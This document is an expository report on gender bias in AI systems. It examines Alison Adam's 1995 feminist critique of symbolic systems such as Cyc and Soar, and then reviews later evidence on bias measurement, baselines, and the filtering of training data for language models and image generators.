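# Gender bias in AI systems: Alison Adam's 1995 feminist critique and the evidence since

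## Background: two ways of building AI, and what counts as gender bias

Gender bias in artificial intelligence means, loosely, that a system treats or portrays women and men differently in a way that disadvantages one of them. Most research on it dates from the past decade, but in 1995 Alison Adam, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology, argued that AI systems presented the outlook of the men who built them as everybody's knowledge, and could therefore help preserve existing inequality. The systems of her day worked very differently from ChatGPT.

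### Rules that people write by hand

Adam was writing about symbolic AI, which consists of facts and rules that people write by hand. Its best-known product was the expert system, a program that gives specialist advice in one narrow field. MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s, advised physicians on treating bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a 1984 chapter by MYCIN's builders, describes two main parts: a knowledge base, which stores the facts and rules, and an inference engine, which applies them to each case.

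Most of MYCIN's knowledge took the form of if-then rules. Rule 27, from the University of Texas at Austin's *Rule-Based Systems* page, is roughly this: if the organism is gram-negative (a standard dye test leaves it pink instead of purple), is rod-shaped and is anaerobic (it lives without oxygen), then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. MYCIN mostly ran such rules backwards. It started from a goal, such as identifying the organism, found the rules whose conclusions were relevant to that goal, and prompted the physician for the facts those rules required.

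Every rule came from a person. Two Stanford physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, stated rules at meetings, and Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, turned them into a working program. The physicians could immediately see what their rules implied. The builders called this kind of work knowledge engineering.

Such a system contains only what someone thought to write down. Adam and Furnival (1995), in *Designing Intersections-Designing Subjectivity*, mention medical systems that ask male patients whether they are pregnant. Researchers called this weakness brittleness. In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat founded Cyc, a project to fix it by having people enter common sense into a computer fact by fact (Keyes and Creel, 2022, *Artificial Knowing Otherwise*). Cyc became one of the main targets of Adam's critique.

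### Patterns that a program draws from data

Most current AI relies on machine learning, in which the system's behaviour comes from patterns in data. The usual method, deep learning, uses a network of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, or weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as a long process of correction in which an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes a mistake, so that the model does better.

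A language model is a machine-learning system trained on a large amount of text to produce text. In the first stage, pre-training, it mostly predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous number of passages. Suppose that in those passages "the nurse said that" is followed by "she" far more often than by "he". Each time "she" follows, training adjusts the model's weights slightly to make "she" a more likely prediction. The model ends up behaving much as if it had a rule that nurses are women, although no engineer wrote one and there is no line of code to delete.

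Pre-training yields a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then shapes how it behaves. Developers train it further on chosen examples, and they often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and the model is rewarded for the kind they prefer. Human judgement therefore still enters through the people who select and filter the data and those who rate the answers. Post-training can weaken an association left by pre-training, leave it unchanged, or overcorrect it, which is one reason two models that learned from similar text can behave differently. Image generators also learn from examples, in the form of captioned pictures.

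The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes AI models from AI systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access, so a test result for one may not hold for the other. The report also notes that developers disclose little about their training data, so outside testers have to infer a good deal from the outputs.

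### Whose knowledge?

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge. Feminist epistemology studies whose knowledge counts as knowledge and how gender affects this. Philosophers traditionally write a claim to knowledge as "S knows that p", where p is a statement and S, the knowing subject, could be anybody. Feminist epistemologists do not object to this for a statement such as "grass is green", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*. Who S is matters more for a question such as what counts as sexual harassment, because people's experience and position affect what they notice and how they describe it. Philosophers call this situated knowledge. Expert systems raise the issue concretely, because somebody has to decide who the expert is.

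Adam and Furnival divided the field into three strands, a standard division at the time. The first was feminist empiricism. Feminist empiricists hold that sexism in science is bad science, and that researchers can get rid of it by following neutral procedures more strictly. Adam and Furnival argued that this is not radical enough, because feminist empiricists tacitly keep the masculine as the norm and ask only that women be treated fairly by that norm.

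Standpoint theory, which grew out of Marxism, holds that people in subordinate positions are better placed than those above them to see certain things, especially about power. A modest version is hard to dispute, since a car mechanic knows better than the owner what is wrong with the car. Feminist versions point, for example, to caring for children and adults, work that women mostly do and that theories centred on mind and reason tend to overlook. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* therefore concludes that research on power should begin with the lives of the marginalised. Adam and Furnival doubted that oppression makes anyone's description of the world accurate. They also complained that standpoint theory, like empiricism, assumes a single truth.

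Feminist postmodernism gives up that assumption. It holds that every observer sees from a particular position, that no description is complete, and that any claim to speak for everyone is suspect, including a claim to speak for all women. Adam and Furnival found this view the most useful, but with a reservation. If no account is truer than another, then "anything goes", which feminist politics cannot accept because it holds that some arrangements are wrong.

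Feminist standpoint theory and feminist empiricism have since converged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most standpoint theorists have stopped looking for one standpoint that all women share, and most feminist empiricists now accept that knowers are situated and that values play a part in inquiry. Adam and Furnival dismissed only the simplest kind of empiricism, but most later research on bias in AI takes a similar approach, in which researchers count, test and compare the results with a standard. Someone who shares Adam's outlook can accept the results and still ask who chose the standard.

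### Difference, stereotype and hierarchy

People use "gender bias" for several things. A gender difference is a gap between women and men as groups; most nurses are women, for instance. A stereotype is a general belief about what women or men are like, which people then apply to individuals. According to *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes* (2019), the usual beliefs are that men take charge and women attend to others. One explanation is that people see women doing most of the caring and service work and infer that women have the traits that suit it. Stereotypes can also become demands. *Comparing Prescriptive and Descriptive Gender Stereotypes About Children, Adults, and the Elderly* (2018) separates beliefs about what women and men typically do from beliefs about what they should do, such as that women should be warm and avoid dominance.

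A gender hierarchy is an ordering in which men, or work and traits linked to men, get more status, pay or authority. Status here means inequality in esteem, respect and honour, as Ridgeway and Markus (2022) define it in *The Significance of Status*.

A program that writes "she" for every nurse is stereotyping nurses. It also supports a hierarchy only if it has some further effect, perhaps making readers think less of nursing or steering women away from better-paid work. Adam warned about hierarchy, so a study that finds stereotypes in a system's output supports only part of her warning.

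Researchers also distinguish between two kinds of harm, as Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, explained in a 2017 keynote reported by Gizmodo. Allocative harm is the loss of a good such as a job, a loan or a service. Representational harm is being portrayed in a demeaning or stereotyped way, or left out altogether. Many researchers have assumed, without checking, that representational harm is an early sign of allocative harm. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty gave allocative harm as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. That proportion has probably risen since, because the survey ends in May 2020, before researchers began to run hiring experiments on chatbots. Blodgett and colleagues also argued that representational harm is bad in its own right, even when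 it doesn't lead to allocative harm.

### Compared with what?

Calling an output biased means comparing it with a standard, known as the baseline. Suppose women make up 30% of a country's engineers, and an image generator asked for pictures of engineers shows women 30% of the time. Its output matches the employment figures exactly but falls 20 percentage points short of equal shares. The proper baseline can't be determined from the pictures alone. Someone who wants them to show the country as it is will choose the employment figures, while someone who worries about what girls conclude from them may well choose equal shares.

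Sometimes the choice of standard hardly matters. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion (1.5, 2.1, XL and 3 Medium) with US labour statistics. Women are 48% of scientists in the statistics but between 1% and 18% of those in the images, which is far too low by either standard.

The choice of baseline can also change whether a result counts as bias. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, tested commercial image generators in July and August 2025 with a tool from Contreras's own company, Aymara. In stereotypically female professions, 22.5% of the images showed men, a heavy skew towards women if the baseline is equal shares. But men hold 17.0% of those jobs in the US and 19.7% worldwide, according to figures that Contreras had four language models look up. Against that baseline, the generators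 showed, if anything, slightly too many men. Contreras concludes that the models amplify occupational stereotypes. The results support this for stereotypically male professions (93.0% men in the images, 81.1% in the US figures) but not for stereotypically female ones.

In this report, a system reflects an existing imbalance if its output shows the same imbalance, amplifies it if the output shows a larger one, and counteracts it if the output shows a smaller one. If 30% of real engineers are women, an image generator that shows 10% women amplifies the imbalance, and one that shows 45% counteracts it. A generator that shows 80% women is harder to classify. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) counts a bias as "reduced" whenever the majority group's share falls, so it would count this generator as reducing bias even though a 70% male majority has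 become an 80% female one.

The existing imbalance can also be the one in the training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues introduced this form of the measure in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017). Women were 66% of the people cooking in the photographs used to train their image-recognition model, and 84% in the labels the model gave to new photographs. The result may depend on the wording of the prompt. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) reports that women were 29.8% of the accountants in Stable Diffusion's training images, and between 5.4% and 45.2% of the accountants it generated, depending on which of four prompts the researchers used. The model amplified the imbalance with one of the prompts and reduced it with the other three.

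Part of the measure's appeal, as the survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) notes, is that people can use it without agreeing that equal shares are fair. Wang and Russakovsky (2021) add in *Directional Bias Amplification* that it never conflicts with accuracy, because a model that makes no errors has zero amplification, whereas requiring equal shares forces errors wherever the true shares are unequal. They also acknowledge that the measure treats the pattern in the data as the correct target, which makes it a poor guide to the fair allocation of resources. This is a serious limitation for Adam's question, because a system that exactly reproduced an unequal world would show no amplification but could still help to keep that world unequal.

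### Kinds of evidence

Researchers study gender bias in AI in several ways. Some measure the numbers a model uses to represent words, which shows what associations it learned in training but not whether they ever reach a user. Others test many models on the same fixed set of sentences, so they can compare the models on those sentences only. In an audit, researchers test a system from outside by systematically giving it inputs and recording its outputs. An audit can establish what a search engine, image generator or advertising platform was showing people at the time, but usually not why.

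To find out whether gender itself makes the difference, researchers have to change a person's gender and nothing else. Social scientists have long tested employers this way with correspondence experiments, in which they submit applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as a first name. Researchers can give the same applications to a language model. Because the applications are invented, these tests cannot show what happened to any real applicant. Case reports and official investigations can document real people's losses, but they give little idea of how common such losses are.

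Adam's warning also depends on whether biased output changes what people believe and decide, which can't be learned from testing a machine and requires experiments on people. The source of the bias is a separate question, and the best evidence on it comes from studies that change the training data or the model and then measure the bias again.

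## What Adam argued in 1995

Adam set out her argument in three papers in 1995 and again in her 1998 book, *Artificial Knowing*. She published *Embodying Knowledge* in the *European Journal of Women's Studies* and *Artificial intelligence and women's knowledge* in *Women's Studies International Forum*. She wrote the third paper, on an advice system for sex discrimination law, with Chloe Furnival, her former master's student.

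The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle and the mathematician Roger Penrose, all well-known critics of AI, had already argued in different ways that a computer program could not really be intelligent. Adam and Furnival complained that this debate ignored race, class and gender, and so did not address whether AI systems reinforce existing power structures. Adam asked whose knowledge a system contains and what kind of knowledge it is. These questions would apply even to an expert system that did everything its builders hoped for, because it would still contain somebody's view of the subject.

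Other feminists had written about AI before Adam. Toupin (2025), in *Feminist Yapay Zekâyı Şekillendirmek*, a history of feminist AI in Turkish translation, names Sue Curry Jansen, Lucy Suchman and Sherry Turkle as 1980s scholars whose work Adam built on. Jansen later returned to the subject in *What Was Artificial Intelligence?* (2002), which examined the stories AI scientists told about the intelligence they hoped to create. She thought these stories revealed a great deal about the scientists. In 1989, Margaret Bruce and Adam had published an assessment of how expert systems might affect women's lives. Halberstam (1991), in *Automating Gender*, took the work of the computing pioneer Alan Turing as a sign that the technology of intelligence might be closely linked to the "technology of gender".

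### The knower who could be anybody

Adam used the philosophers' formula "S knows that p" to split her question in two, asking who S is and what may count as p. Her 1998 book covers S in its third chapter, *The Knowing Subject in AI*, and p in its fourth.

Builders of expert systems, like most philosophers, assumed that it makes no difference who the knower is. They treated the knowledge in a system as what anyone with enough expertise would know, so the expert who supplied it could be ignored. But the standard advice to builders was to rely on one expert, because several would not agree. Adam and Furnival took this advice as a tacit admission that the knower does matter. If experts disagree, the system holds one expert's view, and the views of everyone else, including women, rank below it or are missing. They called this ordering a perspectival hierarchy, a term from the philosopher Lorraine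 Code.

The book describes the ideal knower in more detail, as a rational individual in a "normal" situation who perceives the world through his own senses and depends on nobody else for knowledge. Valentina Mello Ferreira Pinto, a student at York University in Toronto, quotes this description in *Adam's view on AI and its specific problems*. But people get most of what they know from other people, and somebody has to decide which situations are normal.

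Adam and Furnival also objected that the ideal is masculine. The tradition they were criticising ranks objectivity above subjectivity, much as it ranks men's supposed rationality above women's supposed lack of it. People who resemble the ideal are treated as simply knowing the facts, while others may have their views dismissed as "crazy" or "abnormal".

None of this requires anyone to have intended to exclude women. In *Artificial Knowing*, Adam explains that AI researchers increasingly thought of themselves as engineers whose job was to build things that worked, which allowed them to put aside hard questions about the nature of intelligence. She had some sympathy, because too much philosophy can stop a project from producing a working system. But builders who don't ask who the knower is still make an assumption about it, usually that the knower is someone like themselves.

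### Cyc

Her main example was Cyc, Lenat's common-sense project. American industry funded it with large grants, and when Adam and Furnival wrote, Lenat expected to complete it in the mid-1990s. The knowledge base was meant to contain what a person must already know to understand a one-volume encyclopaedia, including facts too obvious to appear in one, such as that if I am in Manchester, my left foot is in Manchester too. In a 1990 book, Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha hoped that by 1999 nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc running on it. According to Keyes and Creel, Cyc was first ready for commercial use in 2016.

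Cyc's design assumes that everyone shares one body of common sense. Lenat and Guha wrote that it belonged equally to a professor, a waitress, a six-year-old child and, they joked, even a lawyer. Because everyone was supposed to share it, the system had no reason to record whose knowledge it was. Adam and Furnival found almost no mention of a knower in Cyc until they looked at how it handled disagreement.

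A program that reasons from stored statements cannot simply accept two conflicting theories, such as a Marxist and a capitalist theory of economics, because it could then derive contradictory conclusions. Cyc's builders therefore entered one view as knowledge and tagged the others as beliefs held by certain people. Physical observation or the agreement of other people could support a belief, but Lenat and Guha were wary of agreement. They thought that "cobelieving communities", groups of people who share a belief, make it easy to spread rumour, prejudice and superstition.

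Anything without a tag belonged to the category TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe. Lenat and Guha thought very little in it was open to question. Their examples include the statement that people have two arms and two legs.

Adam and Furnival objected that this arrangement gives the builders' beliefs a higher status than anyone else's. The system records a minority view as something somebody believes, but records the builders' view as fact. They therefore described Cyc as a kind of "hegemony maintenance" system, one that helps a dominant group's outlook stay dominant. They also denied that the builders could settle such conflicts by observing the world, since people's theories affect what they observe. This argument is more convincing for economics than for simple anatomical facts, such as those about left feet.

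The category's name complicates their criticism a little, because it plainly labels the contents as the builders' beliefs. Someone on the project evidently knew that they were, so it is hard to accuse the builders of hiding their point of view. But Lenat and Guha's published ambition was to supply the whole world with a "consensus reality", and the label sat inside the knowledge base, where a person using another program that relied on Cyc would have had no particular reason to see it.

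Adam's best example of how the builders' position could affect what they typed in concerns speeding. Cyc stored as knowledge, not as belief, the rule that a driver less than five miles per hour over the limit is unlikely to get a ticket. The version Keyes and Creel quote applies only to America in the middle or late twentieth century, so the builders had noticed that time and place matter, but not that the driver does. Adam pointed out that the chance of a ticket can depend on the driver's gender, age and race, and on the type of car. A builder whom the police seldom stop could easily enter the rule without noticing the omission.

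This is a good but small example. Adam and Furnival gave no example of an entry that demeans women. They worried about what would happen if builders used the same method for statements about how people ought to be, such as how women or people of different races should behave, or what rights disabled people should have. The builders would not tag such a statement if they agreed with it. Women, children and ethnic minorities might then become the suspect "cobelieving communities".

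In their warning, they wrote that Cyc "could be designed to buttress existing prejudice and inequity" or else "to expose unfairness and inequality". They did not say that Cyc had harmed anyone or that AI was bound to do so.

They also had more practical doubts about using Cyc in law. Common sense differs from country to country, which is one reason legal systems differ, and it changes over time, sometimes quickly. In 1994 *The Guardian* reported on a case in which a father won custody of his two children because his ex-wife "worked too hard", despite the common assumption that children are nearly always better off with their mother. A system like Cyc would keep the old assumption until somebody edited it. Public argument over such cases helps change opinion and eventually law, but a system that stores only the consensus leaves that argument out.

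### Soar and the students

Soar, the second system in Adam's book, solves problems by searching for a series of moves that leads to its goal. It contains no encyclopaedia of common sense. Its founder, the American computer scientist Allen Newell, wanted a general account of how intelligent beings solve problems. The name originally stood for State, Operator and Result. A state is how things stand now, an operator is a permitted move, and the result is the state the move produces. If a problem is too complicated to solve directly, the program creates a smaller one, called a subgoal, and works on that first.

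Newell based his method on close study of people solving problems. According to Keyes and Creel, those people were young men at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, all but one college-educated. They worked on what Adam called "rather unnatural tasks", including cryptarithmetic, in which the solver works out which digit each letter stands for. She described the result as a model of knowledge drawn from a few young, technically educated male students, probably white and probably middle-class, in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

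As it stands, this is a complaint about sampling that a feminist empiricist could also make. It would be easy to test by giving the puzzles to women, older people and people who left school at sixteen, and seeing whether they break them into subgoals too. Adam did not do this, and the result could have gone either way, because a small and unrepresentative sample can still show something true of everyone. She did establish that Soar's developers treated the identity of their subjects as irrelevant to whether the theory applied to people in general.

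Her objection to the choice of problems seems to me harder to answer. Pinto's *Expert Systems*, which summarises this part of the book, contrasts a chess problem, which Soar could handle, with working out the most efficient way to cook and also fetch the children from school. Chess has fixed rules, one goal and a player who works alone. The parent has several goals at once and may do best by asking a neighbour for help. Soar's developers could probably have represented the timing of the two jobs as states and moves, so Pinto's claim that the program would break goes too far. But someone who studies only how individuals solve neat puzzles will learn little about how people manage problems together.

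### Knowing how

The other half of the formula is p, the statement. Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. A person can know that bread dough needs kneading and still not know how to knead it. Symbolic AI could store the first kind of knowledge, because someone could write it down, but it had no obvious way to store the second.

Adam's clearest illustration comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, who studied physicists building a new type of laser, the TEA laser, in the 1970s. Experienced laser physicists who had read all the published papers could not get one to work until they had served a short apprenticeship in a laboratory that was building them. The people in that laboratory had what Collins called tacit knowledge, which Adam explains as knowledge they did not know they had. Such knowledge is a problem for an expert system, because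 a knowledge engineer can type in only what the expert can state.

People acquire much of this knowledge by having a body. Dreyfus had already argued that common sense depends on growing up with a human body among other people, and that no list of statements could replace it. Adam accepted this and added gender, drawing on the standpoint theorist Hilary Rose's work on caring. Looking after a baby takes a great deal of skill, much of it physical and hard to put into words, and an AI system made of statements can't represent it. Adam argued that, as a result, the skills traditionally expected of women don't count as knowledge.

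Adam's own example of the laser builders raises a difficulty for this argument. They were physicists, in a field made up largely of men, and their know-how was just as hard to write down as a parent's. Adam herself says that know-how is common to all academic disciplines and that there is nothing mystical about it. If symbolic AI leaves out everybody's practical skill, it does not single out women. The argument still works if women's work depends more heavily on unwritten skill, or if people value that skill less when women have it. The second seems more plausible. A physicist who can't explain how he got the laser to work still has a reputation as an expert, and a knowledge engineer might well interview him, but few would have thought of interviewing a mother. That is a claim about whom people regard as experts, so the argument is again about S.

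### The systems Adam's students built

The earliest use of the term "feminist artificial intelligence" that Toupin could find is in the conclusion of Adam's *Artificial intelligence and women's knowledge*. Adam suggested there that feminists could use ordinary AI for their own purposes and should also intervene in AI itself. She and her students tried to do both.

Furnival built the first system for her master's dissertation in 1993. It advised people who thought they had suffered sex discrimination, which in Britain fell under the Sex Discrimination Act of 1975. A woman bringing a case under the Act had to prove that she had fared worse than a man would have in the same circumstances. Adam and Furnival disliked this requirement because it made men's lives the standard. They also thought many women would hesitate to complain, either because they did not recognise that anyone had violated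 their rights or because they had learned not to make trouble.

The program was written in PROLOG, a language based largely on logical facts and rules. The user, who might be a woman or a man and needed no legal knowledge, described the features of the case in a dialogue with the system. The system then retrieved past cases with matching features and advised the user on what to do next. According to Keyes and Creel, most legal expert systems of the period were designed to assess whether a case would succeed. Furnival's left that assessment to the user. Adam and Furnival wanted to avoid raising false hopes, since a woman would still have to win under the existing law, but they also did not want the system to dissuade her from pursuing a good case.

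They described the system as a translator, an idea they took from an earlier program that helped people claim social security benefits. It could help a user turn a vague suspicion into a complaint in terms the law recognises. For example, what a colleague called "harmless flirtation" might turn out to be sexual harassment. They suggested putting the system in public libraries, job centres and Citizens Advice Bureaux, which give free advice, because the Equal Opportunities Commission had only four regional offices in Britain and the bureaux were overloaded.

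Adam and Furnival never tested the system on a wider population, citing a lack of time and resources. So there is no evidence on whether users understood it, felt more confident or brought better cases. The system also openly reflected its builders' outlook. A designer who thought most complaints of harassment were exaggerated would have written different translations. Adam and Furnival would presumably have agreed, since they objected to Cyc for presenting a point of view as neutral, and they stated their own in their paper.

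Maureen Scott, another master's student, built the second system, which dealt with misunderstandings in conversation between women and men. It was based on the premise that women do most of the work of repairing these conversations. Scott gathered the system's knowledge by interviewing feminists, and she treated women as the experts in its design. According to Toupin, this system never got beyond a student dissertation either. Adam said that such projects brought in no research money and usually had to fit within students' dissertations.

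Adam admitted that the two systems had solved little. Like the systems she criticised, they turned experience into statements and rules, and she thought them just as disembodied. She also worried that they reproduced the existing social order. She defended them on the grounds that no other tools existed yet and that nobody could know what was possible without trying. Feminist AI might at least "make a few scratches in the masonry", a phrase from the book that Toupin (2022) quotes in *Shaping Feminist Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*.

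### Four claims

Adam's argument contains four claims that evidence could support or undermine, although she did not present it as a list of hypotheses. Testing each claim requires different evidence.

1. **The builders' outlook enters the system.** For Cyc this is true almost by definition, because people typed in every fact and labelled the result as their own beliefs. The claim becomes interesting only if different builders would have produced a noticeably different system.
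2. **A partial view passes as universal.** This depends on how a system presents its contents and on how users take them. An opinion with its author's name attached does not pass as universal, even if it is prejudiced.
3. **The system leaves some knowledge out.** Every system leaves something out. Adam's version requires the gaps to fall more heavily on what women know, or on work that women mostly do.
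4. **The cost falls on people lower in the hierarchy.** To show this, someone has to find people who lost a job, a legal case or other people's respect, and show that the system contributed.

The first three claims can be true without the fourth. Adam's book explains why by quoting a passage from the sociologist Judy Wajcman. When American campaigners got pavements and buildings redesigned for people with physical disabilities, nobody was thinking of women pushing prams, but the new pavements helped them too. Designers cannot fully predict or control how people will use what they make, so knowing who built a system is not enough to know its effects. The fourth claim can also be true without the first. An all-women team could build a hiring program that disadvantages women if the program learned from the records of an employer that had disadvantaged them.

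Adam thought AI's mistakes about people would tend to favor those who already had power. A system that disadvantaged men as often as women would therefore count against the fourth claim as she meant it.

### What can be said against the argument

Adam measured nothing, which is the most obvious complaint about her argument. She and Furnival concluded that Cyc contained a professional middle-class male view of the world because professional middle-class men had built it, but they did not check how many entries reflected such a view. They could have taken a few hundred untagged statements and asked women and men from different classes and countries which ones they accepted. If nearly everybody had accepted nearly all of them, Lenat would have had a good answer to their criticism.

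Adam had a partial reply. In *The Knowing Subject in AI* she concedes that Cyc and Soar were "somewhat removed from public use as yet". She was therefore less interested in how people used them than in what they implied about who knows things and what counts as knowledge. A critic can examine those implications by reading the design, and the belief tags are evidence about the design. Her reading shows that Cyc had a mechanism for turning the builders' opinions into facts, but not how often the mechanism did any damage. She could have had no evidence on the fourth claim, since systems that the public did not use could not yet have harmed the public.

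The other serious complaint is that the phrase "women's knowledge" is essentialist, meaning that it implies all women share some fixed nature. If Adam meant that women by nature know things in a bodily, practical and caring way, she was repeating an old stereotype, and an AI system based on that idea would have repeated it too. Scott's program came close to doing this, since it assumed from the start that women are the ones who repair conversations.

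Adam recognised this danger. She said that the program's model of women's speech was white, middle-class and Anglo-American, and probably would not fit even the speech of Jewish New Yorkers. In her book she reported a warning from the scholars Keith Grint and Rosalind Gill that studies which take masculinity for granted without explaining it tend towards essentialism. She also had reservations about the historian Brian Easlea, who had blamed scientists' urge to dominate nature on men's envy of childbirth. She had found his books exciting in the early 1980s, but thought feminists might by then find them dated, and she noted his enthusiasm for an idealised femininity. She preferred the work of Cynthia Cockburn, whose detailed studies showed that women's relationship to technology is not fixed and is often ambivalent.

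An anecdote from the book, which Toupin retells, supports the same reading. A man at a workshop asked Adam how a fighter plane would look different if a feminist designed it. She answered that feminists do not design fighter planes. Many feminists would dispute that, but her answer is not essentialist, because it concerns what feminists should choose to build and does not appeal to a feminine style of engineering.

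So the charge does not defeat Adam's argument, provided that "women's knowledge" means what particular women learn from particular kinds of work. She was less careful about men. Her case against Cyc relies heavily on the idea of "middle-class male professional knowledge", but neither she nor Furnival asked how far the men who built it agreed with one another. If women differ too much for one model to represent them all, men presumably do too, so we can infer less from the sex of Cyc's builders about what they entered than her argument requires.

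## How the argument was carried over to systems that learn from data

Adam's case against Cyc doesn't apply unchanged to ChatGPT, because Cyc's builders entered every fact themselves, while nobody typed "nurses are women" into a language model. The builders of a language model have not read most of the text it learned from and would disagree with a good deal of it. The complaint that a system reflects one expert's view is also weaker, because the text comes from millions of people who often contradict each other.

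Machine learning also avoids part of Adam's objection about know-how. People recognise faces without being able to say how, and a program can learn to do so from photographs without anyone writing down a rule. But this requires recorded examples, and people rarely record skills such as calming a baby.

Her point about the missing knower holds up better. Cyc at least tagged minority opinions as somebody's beliefs, but a language model's weights have no such tags, and a user usually can't find out whose writing an answer draws on. Vendramin, in *Is Artificial Intelligence Gender-Free?*, applies Adam's argument to current systems and warns that their output seems objective because it looks impersonal. ChatGPT's response to Vendramin in December 2023 was that developers aim for models that are as neutral as possible. Vendramin replied that developers can hardly be unbiased themselves, which is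 true, but a biased developer can still measure and reduce a model's bias.

### Three ways in

In 1996, a year after Adam's papers, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published a classification of bias in computer systems that applies to both hand-written rules and learned patterns. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists their three categories as preexisting bias, which comes from social institutions and practices; technical bias, which comes from technical constraints; and emergent bias, which arises in the context of use.

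Wikipedia's biographies are an example of preexisting bias. The Signpost (2025), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers, reports that roughly 20% of biographies in the English edition are about women. A model trained on Wikipedia learns that imbalance, much of which comes from centuries when few women could hold the posts that earn people biographies.

Technical bias can arise in the automatic filters that developers use to remove harmful text, since there is too much text for people to read. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared several kinds of filter. Every filter that relied on rules or on a trained classifier removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, presumably because so much abusive and sexual text is about women. Their designers may well have wanted to protect women.

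Emergent bias can appear when people use a system on a group it was not designed for. Developers built and tested risk-assessment tools for criminal courts mainly on men, according to the Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026). In validation studies of two such tools, women were rearrested less often than men with the same score, so the tools overstated the danger women posed.

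### Who writes the text

The Pew Research Center (2026) notes that language models learn from Wikipedia. *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (Wiki Education, 2025) reports that in the 2024 survey of Wikipedia editors, 80% identified as male, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse, while 4% preferred not to say. The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents could choose several categories. Women's share in the United States is slightly higher, at 16% to 18%. The Wikimedia Foundation sent out the next survey, *Community Insights 2026*, on 16 April 2026.

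Wikipedia's coverage of women can improve even while most of its editors are men. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a study of 5,825 biology professors at American research universities. Until 2018, the women were significantly less likely than the men to have a Wikipedia biography. By 2024 they were 25% more likely to have one, and theirs tended to be longer. Volunteers in Women in Red, a project that writes missing biographies of women, had created 78 of the 163 women's biographies added since 2015. Women's share of American editors had barely moved in recent years, so a fairly small organised group changed the coverage of these professors.

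Recruiting more women has limits because editors have to rely on published sources, which, Georgetown University points out, have historically excluded women's perspectives. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) illustrates the gender imbalance in publishing, estimating that men were 92% of Japanese book authors in 1944 and still about 66% in 1998. The estimates rely on the language model GPT-4o mini, which inferred the authors' gender from their names.

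Text by women can be as stereotyped as text by men. *Shirtless and Dangerous* (2016) compared how men and women on an online fiction site described their characters. Both sexes associated punching with male characters, for example, to almost the same degree. Across all the verbs and adjectives, the correlation between male and female authors was 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. A program that guessed an author's gender from the stereotypes in the story was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding more of these women's stories to a training set would hardly change what a model learned about women.

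Counting how often women are mentioned can also mislead. *ROBBIE* (2023) found the word "female" in more documents than "male" in most of the training sets it examined, with some of the largest gaps in Wikipedia and web pages. Writers may mention sex more often when they find it unusual, as in "female engineer", so the higher count doesn't mean that women dominate the text. The paper found no strong evidence that a model's biases directly follow these word frequencies.

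### Who selects it

Developers throw away much of the text they collect, and their choice of filter affects whose writing remains. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page. One set of rules, from DeepMind's language model Gopher, rejects pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. These rules removed 47% of the pages from sites in a "fashion, women" group but only 19% of those from legal sites.

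Other filters score a page by how closely it resembles text that developers consider good. Lucy and colleagues used one based on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and kept only the top-scoring tenth of all pages. This filter kept 43% of game developers' pages and 34% of software engineers' pages. They also used a filter based on Wikipedia and dropped the lowest-scoring tenth, which removed 20% of the pages by people who called themselves "momma". However, a filter meant to detect English favoured people who called themselves "mummy".

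Lucy and colleagues chose not to record the owners' gender, so they did not show that filters remove women's writing. The fashion sites probably did badly because many were shops with pictures and product lists but little prose. The study found that pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on the filters that use a model of good text. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) had found a similar preference in GPT-3's filter, which favoured school newspapers from wealthier, more educated and urban areas. Part of Adam's claim about builders therefore still holds, because a developer who picks Wikipedia or Reddit as the model of good text decides whose writing counts, even without entering any facts by hand.

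### Training without pooling the data

Keyes and Creel think Adam's question "whose knowledge?" has become more pressing because AI is now much more common. Developers rely on large free collections, such as Wikipedia and the photo site Flickr, which hold what their contributors thought worth recording. Somebody also decides what problem a system should solve and what counts as a good answer. A search engine, for instance, gives one ranking as if everyone wanted the same thing. Keyes and Creel cite the scholar Safiya Noble's finding that an image search for "business attire" returned only white men in suits.

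Keyes and Creel doubt that collecting more data about women is enough to remedy the bias. It may entrench one idea of what women are like. It can also strengthen organisations that the people in the data do not control, and some people have good reasons to keep their data to themselves. When critics complained that face recognition worked badly for some groups, companies used the complaint to justify collecting images of more varied faces, which extended surveillance to more people.

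Maureen Scott's program for repairing conversations between women and men shows the difficulty. To build it with ordinary machine learning, a company would first have to gather a vast number of women's conversations in one place. The company would then own both the data and the model, even though the women had supplied the knowledge.

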